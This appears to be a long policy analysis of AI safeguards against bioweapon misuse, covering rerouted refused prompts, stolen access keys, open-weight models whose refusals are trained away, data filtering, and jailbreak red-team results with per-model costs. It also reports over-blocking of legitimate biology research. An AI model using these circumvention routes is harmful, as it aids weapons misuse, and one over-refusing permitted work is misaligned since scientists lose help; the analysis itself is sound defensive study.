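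Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests from the September 2026 cases that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. In a case involving a grant proposal on the chikungunya virus, Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the researchers' platform bypassed regional restrictions and automatically sent rejected prompts to another AI model. Anthropic's filter stopped Claude from helping, but a user of such a platform may lose only a few seconds when one company refuses. Whether the user gets help then depends on the least protected model connected to the platform.

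Data retention also varies with the customer. In June, Anthropic announced that it would keep all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, including traffic through third parties, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. By September, eligible businesses could use Fable with no retention while they waited for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under that system, the business stores the data in its own cloud, where automated monitoring checks it, and by default the business's own staff do any human review. Until the system arrives, real-time filters still protect these accounts, but a later review would have little data to search. These customers are identifiable companies, which reduces the danger, but some remains because their employees or end users may be unknown to Anthropic.

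An application can also limit what people do with a restricted model. Help Net Security reports that enterprise customers who have not joined the cyber programme can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. They can use the model for that one job but have no open conversation in which to ask for anything else. A similar product for interpreting clinical samples, for example, might give biologists some of the benefit of Mythos with much less vetting, provided users could not steer it towards other work.

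Fine-tuning, which Anthropic warned about in 2025, is probably the hardest service to cover to the same standard, because the filters would still run but the customer may have weakened the model's refusals.

### A false applicant or a stolen key

An attacker who gained approval as a trusted customer, or stole a trusted customer's access key, would get answers without the loss of quality that jailbreaks often cause. Anthropic judged this route unlikely overall because it monitors how trusted customers use the model, has contractors look for leaked keys, and sets security requirements for exempt organisations.

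That seems right about fraudulent applications from Karnofsky's novice. Someone with $50,000 and no institution would have to invent a laboratory convincing enough to pass a manual check, or get a job at a real one. People who already work in science pose a greater danger. According to the US intelligence assessment that Anthropic cites in its August post, several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state can give an applicant a genuine employer and a plausible project.

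In the September cases, Anthropic could not be sure what the researchers intended, which shows how little the science alone may reveal. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the researchers had evaded the controls on blocked regions and disguised the purpose of their work, and Anthropic banned the associated accounts. The concealment made the decision to ban them easier. An approved insider who uses a real name, works in a permitted country and describes a real project gives the developer none of these signs. Monitoring then has to identify misuse from the research questions alone, which is the difficulty that vetting was supposed to solve.

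OpenAI's conditions about insiders are sensible, because an employer can see things a model developer cannot, such as what a scientist orders or does in the laboratory. The value of these conditions depends on how seriously each customer takes them, and the 24-hour deadline starts only when the customer suspects something.

Stolen credentials are a problem of numbers. The average count of stolen credentials working at any moment is

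$$\text{thefts per year} \times \frac{\text{days before someone closes each one}}{365}$$

Suppose 10,000 people have exempt access and thieves obtain the credentials of 1 in 1,000 of them each year, for a total of ten thefts. If each theft goes unnoticed for 30 days, an average of about 0.8 stolen credentials are working at any given time. If customers notice each theft within a day, the average falls to about 0.03. These figures are invented, and most thieves would probably want free computing or help with hacking rather than help with weapons. But twice as many users with the same habits would mean twice as many thefts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported an increase to about 200 organisations in one step, before the biology programme had opened. A developer can offset such growth by detecting thefts faster, or by limiting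 each exemption to the topics its holder works on.

### What legitimate scientists lose

Scientists bear much of the burden of these precautions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers in June, when it emerged that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It said the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. People in other fields therefore got Fable sooner, while biologists got a worse version without being consulted. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

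The measurements show improvement, mostly for people who are not professional biologists. In 2025 a retrained Anthropic classifier wrongly flagged about a fifth of one set of advanced biology questions. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions across all subjects. That average includes biologists, whose rate was far higher. The August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, and Fable 5.2 then had about 40 percent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If both reductions applied to the same mix of requests, about 9 of every 100 original blocks would remain.

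The reductions in blocks probably did not apply equally to all users. In September Anthropic described the 85 percent figure as a reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, and said that life sciences research would still go to its Opus models. The update helped a patient asking about a blood test a great deal, but a toxicologist may have noticed little change. Even after the update, Anthropic wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". All these figures count blocks, so they do not show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

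Losing Fable hinders a scientist less than an outright refusal would, because Opus 5 still answers. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, and attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. The difference is small, but the average includes tasks that the safeguards did not affect. On a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6 percent. An Opus model with relaxed safeguards might therefore be nearly as useful to some biologists as Mythos. The life sciences programme also offers more permissive Opus and Sonnet models.

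Rerouting can also make research harder to repeat. If a different model answers some steps of an analysis, a second laboratory may get different results from the same instructions. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and every fallback. Keeping these records is more of a nuisance for a biologist working alone than for a team with software engineers.

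Vetting may also favour large institutions. A university or drug company already has a security office, lawyers to review an indemnity and somebody who can take responsibility for insider threats. A three-person start-up may have none of these, and an independent researcher has no institution whose mission could match the project. OpenAI limits its special access programme to select institutions with service agreements, and Anthropic's first Mythos participants in biology all came from US organisations. A scientist studying a mosquito-borne disease in a country where it spreads could have had no way to apply, even with a strong case for using the model.

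Developers have made some allowance for smaller groups. In 2026 Anthropic ran a grant programme for rare-disease research, aimed partly at work like that of a small nonprofit it described. It said that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. A grant proposal already contains much of the information a developer needs for vetting, so the applicant has little extra work to do. Anthropic also opened a discounted plan to academic and nonprofit laboratories, but a principal investigator or equivalent has to apply, and the plan did not lift the restrictions on biology.

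Conditions would be fairer if they varied with the danger of the work. A small laboratory that studies inherited metabolic disease could get an exemption for that subject after a fairly light check, while anyone seeking help with dangerous pathogens would face the full set of conditions, whatever the size of their institution. This would need classifiers that can exempt one part of biology without exempting the rest, and Anthropic's move from removing safeguards to refining them is a step toward that.

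## Models whose weights are public

Filters, monitoring and vetting all depend on the developer running the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the developer's involvement. Some developers publish weights so that others can study their models and build on them. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model is in much the same position as one who has stolen the weights of a closed model.

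### What a developer gives up by publishing

A classifier is extra software around the model, so someone running the model at home can leave it out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think developers should still consider supplying filters with an open model, but they acknowledge that users can trivially disable them. The developer can't monitor conversations, because they stay on the user's machine, and has no account to close. It also can't vet users, because nobody needs permission to use the model.

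Refusal training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too, but it is easy to undo because the attacker does not have to teach the model any biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that when OpenAI tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving general ability. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

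A novice doesn't need the skill to remove a public model's safeguards, because one capable person can do it once and post the result. This works like a published universal jailbreak, except that the developer can never fix it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its closed models, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose public weights were being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when they wrote. OpenAI could not recall those downloads even if it took down its own copy.

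### Whether the commitment rules out open release

With current technology, anyone can remove an open model's protections, so Karnofsky sees a case for a further commitment by developers not to release a model over the threshold as an open model. But he calls it an open question whether any particular if-then commitment makes sense for open models, because their potential benefits to the world are especially large. He suggests that a risk might be serious enough to justify restricting closed models but not serious enough to justify giving up those benefits.

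Public weights make independent research easier. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, outside researchers could study the safety of a model close to the frontier without asking a company for access. Public weights also spread control of the technology among more people, which matters to anyone who worries about a few companies holding it all.

A developer that publishes a model over the threshold could hardly keep the promise, so whether to make it is an open question. Publishing the weights immediately violates Karnofsky's condition that terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain them. The short version, "no easy ways", fails as soon as someone posts a copy that no longer refuses. A developer that wants to publish therefore has to show that the model stays below the threshold even after others have altered it, or argue that the benefits justify the risk.

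### Keeping the knowledge out

If a model never learned the dangerous material, removing its refusals exposes much less. Developers can try to achieve this by data filtering, which means removing the relevant documents from the training data before training starts. Karnofsky was doubtful in 2024 because he thought it could be difficult to find all the relevant data, and that removing it might make the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. A developer that discovered a gap afterwards might also have to repeat an expensive training run.

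In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design but differed in what the researchers had removed from their training data. A first filter kept any document with fewer than two words from a list of technical terms. Documents with two or more could go on to a classifier that judged their content. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8 percent of documents in the main phase of training, many of them harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

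To measure the result, the researchers used WMDP's harmless stand-in questions on biology. A model could beat chance on these without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, while guessing should score 25. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model had to rate each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no clear decline.

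O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge a model already has. They used a form of unlearning called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes harmful material. It worked about as well as filtering when people only prompted the model, and rather better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on unrelated encyclopaedia text, as a business might innocently do when adapting a model. The filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions did not change.

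Models whose training data had been filtered resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. That is more than ten times as much as models protected by later unlearning withstood. Unlearning leaves suppressed knowledge in the model, where a little training can revive it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

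These models were small even by the standards of 2025, and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained them to hold a conversation. The tests also measured factual recall, which is only part of what an expert adviser provides.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps don't cost much to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. That is under 0.2 percent of the $50,000 that Karnofsky assumes his attacker has.

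The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training material and knows how to use it. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues think that good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need substantial expert input, and that dangerous material might be harder to assemble than their harmless substitute. The main obstacle for a novice is therefore getting the data, which protects the public only until someone with the expertise retrains the model and shares it.

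Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured the cost of undoing data filtering in protein language models. These models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they matter more for experts than for novices. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viral data out of training as a precaution. The team trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. In the largest, filtering clearly reduced the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins and left its performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most $47 to $79 of computing. The cost rose with model size but was small throughout, and in this case the missing data was available.

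Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, looked for a stronger way to keep knowledge out of models. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from the occasional French phrase in English documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could afford to train were too weak to have dangerous abilities. Their filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. A model filtered by whole documents did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

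Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine. They removed medical documents from the ordinary training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

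| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
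| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the necessary retraining by about 20. Encouragingly, the figure for suppression rose with model size, while the figure for filtering alone did not. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the tokens used in the model's original training. The table can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical text and answering questions about biological threats are different tests. If the factor of 20 carried over to the $100 estimate, which nobody has shown, the attacker would still need only about $2,000 for computing.

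Another approach would let a developer publish a restricted model without training it separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method that concentrates knowledge of each sensitive subject in its own removable module. Without the module, the model behaves much like one trained on filtered data. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, the amount of training required did not grow with the number of versions the developer wanted. A company could in principle publish the model without its virology module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories. However, an attacker could presumably retrain the public version, as with a filtered model.

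### When the prompt supplies what is missing

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues created 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand and use them. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

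O'Brien and colleagues are only partly convincing when they argue that a model adds little if the information is easy to search for. A novice may be unable to understand a technical paper, choose between two that disagree, or apply either to a laboratory problem, and a model that can do these things is doing some of an expert's work. OpenAI found that web browsing substantially improved its models' scores on biological risk tests. But a search can only return what somebody has written down, and much practical laboratory knowledge isn't written down.

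For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. The developer could filter the dangerous material out of training and let only vetted users connect the model to a database that contains it. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would then get much less dangerous information from it.

It is hard to establish how much developers filter their training data in practice. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about the documents that accompany new models. They also conclude that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a niche topic. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered the data for hazardous biological material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss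 with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found little difference on biology tests. Removing half of the data on a subject evidently reduces a model's ability in that subject much less than removing nearly all of it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025, a few weeks after it began treating ChatGPT agent as "high" in biological and chemical capability. Developers of open models had often reported how reliably the released version refused unsafe requests, but this is little evidence of what the model could do after an attacker modified it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company tried to determine before release whether an adversary could train the model to reach the "high" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity,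 and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities available in open models.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated an attack by using the company's best internal training methods to remove the model's refusals and make it as capable as possible in biology. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker has at least 20 times the total budget of Karnofsky's attacker and far more technical skill, which is appropriate because a skilled group can share its altered model with everyone else.

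OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below the "high" level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two models performed about equally. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "high" level even after this training.

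For the second question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. The altered version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest, and on SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. OpenAI had not altered the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, which contributed to the decision to publish.

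This is a much better test than counting refusals, and other developers could copy it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge its limits, including a fairly small training dataset and tests that mostly use harmless substitutes for the real tasks. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release. The result applies to 2025 models. Wallace and colleagues thought that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the "high" level, and that developers would then need new methods to keep releasing models safely.

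### A head start of about four months

How much protection a closed model's safeguards can give depends partly on how soon an open model catches up. Casper and colleagues cite older estimates that open models lag by 6 to 12 months. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months.

The table applies these figures to three releases that their developers treated as over the threshold. The dates show when an equally capable open model would appear if the lag stayed the same.

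| Closed model | Release | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | September 2025 | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | December 2026 | June 2027 |

If Fable 5 had been the first model that could really guide a novice through making a known weapon, its safeguards would have kept that ability from the public until about October 2026. Safeguards on later closed models would not extend that period. They protect abilities beyond those of the best open model, but once an open model can guide a novice through making a known weapon, that help is permanently available to anyone.

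The dates are rough. A general lag may not hold for biology, and thorough filtering of its training data could make an open model worse at dangerous biology than its general ability suggests. The first two rows may also start too early, because both developers acted as a precaution. Finding out whether an open model has crossed the threshold requires testing it with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

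Four months is also shorter than some of the other periods that matter in the commitment, such as the six months that Karnofsky's attacker has. An attacker who started on the day a closed model was released and got no help from it could wait for the open equivalent and still have two months left, or could start later.

### Whether safeguards still matter when an open model is as good

Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what already exists. If an attacker can download an equally capable model with no working safeguards, blocking the same help on a closed model will hardly reduce the danger, though it will still inconvenience scientists. Developers can use the same reasoning to defend publishing a model no better than existing open models. OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss concerned marginal risk.

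Karnofsky's framework includes part of this reasoning, since it says a capability should count as a tripwire only if it would pose a risk beyond those society already faces. Once the help is freely available, another model that offers the same help is unlikely to meet that condition. Anthropic avoids this result by comparing its models with the tools available in 2023.

Safeguards on a closed model do little to keep people from getting help that an open model already provides. But a newly released closed frontier model is usually more capable than every open one. Until an open model catches up, the safeguards restrict access to help that the public can't get by downloading a model, although a less well guarded closed model might also provide it.

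Even a short delay can be valuable. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 30 people a year would attempt an attack with a model's help and 10 percent of them would succeed, while nearly all would fail without it. A four-month delay would then prevent about one successful attack, provided the people it stopped did not try again later. The delay also gives other defences time to improve. Karnofsky's example is fraud, where early incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection before the losses became too large. With a weapon that could kill on a large scale, waiting for early incidents would be too dangerous, so defences have to be improved during the delay. Wallace and colleagues call for broader investment in society's resilience to biological threats. Four months may be enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders at a few companies, but it is probably too short to pass a law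 or build a new system for detecting outbreaks.

A developer can create more delay by publishing in stages. Casper and colleagues describe offering partial access first, which lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the weights are public. A developer whose competitors have already published will be under pressure to keep this first stage short.

Safeguards on closed models are also worth keeping because closed models are easier to use. Anyone with a browser can use an ordinary chatbot, while running a large open model takes expensive hardware and some technical knowledge. Many of the novices in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image, so small obstacles may stop people like them. But a determined attacker has more reason to persist than a trial participant, and companies can host open models behind an ordinary website. Wallace and colleagues believed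 that Perplexity, a search company, was running its research tool on DeepSeek's R1. The difference in convenience will probably shrink as hosting gets cheaper.

The marginal-risk argument is least convincing as a rule for deciding what to publish. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly better than the last one, but the slight improvements add up. On a test scored out of 100, ten successive releases, each four points better than the last, would raise the level available to everyone by 40 points without any single release looking reckless. Four points is about the size of gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek's model. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and say that developers should also consider the absolute risk. The commitment about novices therefore requires testing each open model against the threshold itself, however small its lead over the models already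 available.

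## What attempts to break the safeguards can prove

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, so there is no need to test whether consumers can get past them. For a closed model, that depends on how hard the safeguards are to beat, which developers learn mainly by red-teaming. Karnofsky's red team certifies the safeguards only if it has tried to get the dangerous help and failed. But a failed attempt is weak evidence that the safeguards can't be beaten, and the certificate's value depends on who tried and how.

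### One success and many failures

The developer claims that consumers have no easy way to get weapons help. A tester who gets it in an afternoon refutes the claim, but a failed attempt shows only that the tester's methods did not work in the time available. A thousand more failures would make an easy way less likely without ruling it out, because the next person may try something no tester thought of.

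A failure counts for more if the testers would probably have found an easy way had there been one. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that an easy way exists, and $d$ the probability that the testers find it if it does. After they fail, the probability that it exists is:

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 50 percent. If a team with a 90 percent chance of finding the weakness finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9 percent. If the team had only a 20 percent chance, the same result lowers the probability to 44 percent, so the developer has learned very little. One way to estimate $d$ is to have the team attack a system with known weaknesses and count how many it finds.

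Successful attacks also need interpretation. A jailbreak that took one of the world's best jailbreakers 50 hours does not refute the claim that there are "no easy ways" around the safeguards, and a trick that gets one answer may fail on the next question. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much ability the attacker gains, how wide a range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The gain in ability matters most and limits the effect of the other scores. The draft covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum is still collecting comments and advises against relying on it yet. A version for biology would help outsiders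 judge reports of jailbreaks that don't include information about effort or scope.

### A fixed set of questions and a marking scheme

Tests of safeguards against weapons help now share a common form. The organisers write a fixed set of harmful questions in one domain. The testers look for one strategy that gets answers to all of them, and a grader marks each answer against a rubric, a list of details that a useful answer should contain. Anthropic based its rubrics on details that recurred in a helpful-only model's answers.

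The form follows from what a novice needs. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that non-experts cannot check scientific claims, so they need a model that is reliably accurate, helps with the great majority of their questions and gives specifics instead of general knowledge. An attack that makes a protected model meet all three conditions in effect removes its safeguards.

The result depends heavily on the pass mark. In Anthropic's public challenge, an answer needed three to six points to pass, depending on the question, while the unprotected "helpful-only" model averaged 4.4 to 9.6. The pass mark was about 42 percent of the helpful-only average on the most lenient question and about 91 percent on the strictest. Someone who passed all eight questions therefore did not necessarily have answers as good as the helpful-only model's. They did not necessarily have a universal jailbreak either, because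 the rules treated passing every question with a single strategy as a separate achievement.

The testers also got feedback from the grader, which no real attacker would have. On the sixth question, the successful testers needed at least 40 rounds of it. A novice working alone would have to guess whether an answer was right. But the organisers choose the questions, and some are easier to get past the filters than others. If a real project needed the easier ones, the safeguards would be weaker in practice than the test suggested.

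### The two human tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues reported the first large test of this kind in early 2025. They invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model, and nobody answered more than six with detail similar to that model's.

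The researchers estimated the effort from usage logs and participants' reports. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they describe it as over 3,000 hours.

Anthropic then ran a public challenge with different classifiers and eight questions about chemical weapons. This time, four of the 339 people who passed the first question passed all eight, though not necessarily with a single strategy.

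The failures in the first test were therefore not repeated in the second, though the comparison is loose because the prototype was much stricter. The totals also don't show how long any one person kept trying. 4,720 hours across 405 people averages about 12 hours each. Some participants must have done far more, but a large total can consist mostly of short attempts. If even the best people need at least 33 hours to get through every question, short attempts will nearly always fail, and their failure is weak evidence about what an attacker could do in six months.

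The four winners' average of 50 hours is misleading in the other direction. If the other 335 people each worked for ten hours (an invented figure), the total would be 3,550 hours, or nearly 900 for each success. An attacker who already has the talent would need something like 50 hours, while one who has to recruit people without knowing who has the talent would need closer to 900.

Neither test used the smaller filters that Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic compared those filters with the earlier ones by running attacks from previous bounty testing against both systems, using only attacks that had extracted at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give. The earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attack, blocked 93.1 percent, and the release candidate blocked 98.3 percent, so about a quarter as many attacks got through. This is useful evidence that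 the deployed filters were no worse than the earlier ones, but it comes from old attacks written to beat a different system.

Human testers may also have missed many weaknesses. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system later outperformed nearly all the best bounty entries, so $d$ for the bounties was probably lower than one would expect from the participants' skill.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

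Developers usually test their own safeguards on their own questions, so outsiders cannot compare one company's results with another's. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the results of running the same attacks on models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers began with 67 jailbreaking techniques, most adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

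There were five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests and four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers screened the attacks in three stages:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain. It stayed in for a given model and domain if it worked on at least four.
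2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests in the same domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 75 percent counted as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage takes 240,000 attempts and rejects only about 3 percent of attacks that work three times in four. It also passes about 11 percent of attacks that work one time in four, but the later stages remove these.

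| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The same attacks that failed on Claude and GPT succeeded hundreds of times on Grok and Gemini, so the two zeros do not mean that the attacks were weak. Few red-team reports give readers this much evidence for estimating $d$.

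The two companies that did well, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already seen FAR.AI's work, which may partly explain why their newer models resisted. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that the team had found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 the year before and worked with both companies to mitigate them. That is a real improvement, but it may not extend to a team that uses different methods.

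### What the headline counts include

An attack entered the table if it was universal in any one of the five domains, so the counts include attacks that worked only for explosives or hacking. The breakdown by domain is more relevant to the commitment. For an attacker who screens candidate attacks cheaply before confirming them, Timm and colleagues estimate that a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons costs $102 on Grok 4.5 and $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For radiological and nuclear weapons, the estimates are $136 and $393. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert-built attacks also yielded none for Grok 4.5, although they had yielded ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. xAI had evidently closed the gap in biology while leaving the other domains about as exposed as before, or more so.

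These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, including its test requests and its grader. They are useful for ranking the models but do not measure what a novice would spend. Even so, a few hundred dollars is a tiny fraction of the $50,000 in Karnofsky's example, and one capable person could build similar software and share it.

The results may not show a breach of the commitment, which applies only to models that could guide a novice through making a weapon. The researchers did not test whether either of the weaker models could do this. They checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate or would help anyone succeed.

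### Errors in the grading

Hundreds of thousands of answers were too many to mark by hand, so Timm and colleagues used a language model to grade them. The model scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the rubric it covered. An answer counted as a success only if it passed on all three. To check the grader, members of FAR.AI's red team marked 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the harmless answers as successes, and it missed 23.6 percent of the real successes.

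False positives cannot explain the results for Grok and Gemini. At a false positive rate of 2.3 percent, a useless attack would average fewer than two successes on 72 requests, and it would need 54 to reach the 75 percent bar. The grader's misses matter more, because it missed a third of real successes in biology. If it missed them at random, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67 percent on average, and most such attacks would fall short of the bar. The misses were probably not random, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach the bar in biology. The grader more likely missed borderline answers. Still, the zeros for biology are less reassuring than the zeros for cyberattacks, where the grader missed only 11 percent of real successes.

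The grader's miss rate is unknown for the models that did best, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The hand-marked sample included 200 of their answers, but after a second look the reviewers counted none as a real success, so there were no successes for the grader to miss. The published error rates may also be slightly too low, because the reviewers rechecked only the 84 answers on which person and grader had disagreed, and this could only increase agreement. Before the recheck, the miss rate was 28.5 percent.

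### How many working attacks a clean record allows

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,000 random attacks produced no universal jailbreak. Suppose a share $q$ of all the possible combinations would work. The chance that 1,000 independent random draws all miss is:

$$(1-q)^{1000}$$

If $q$ were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 1 in 23,000, so we can dismiss that value. If $q$ were 0.3 percent, the chance would be about 5 percent, so by the usual convention the test supports an upper limit of about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this limit at about $3/n$ after $n$ failures and no successes.

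FAR.AI's techniques combine in more than 100 million ways, so 300,000 combinations could work without exceeding the test's limit of 0.3 percent.

| Random attacks, none successful | Upper limit on the share that work | Working combinations this allows among 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number of working combinations may be zero. But an attacker needs only one, and random testing cannot bring the limit near one without covering almost the whole space. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single working combination among 100 million, testers would have to try 95 million.

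The limit also assumes that the test detects working attacks. If the grader missed enough successes that half of the truly universal jailbreaks scored below the threshold, the limit would double to 0.6 percent, or 600,000 combinations. The 500 expert-built attacks do not lower the limit, because the red-teamer chose them deliberately and the calculation requires random draws. They are still good evidence, perhaps better than the random ones, but nobody can turn them into a percentage.

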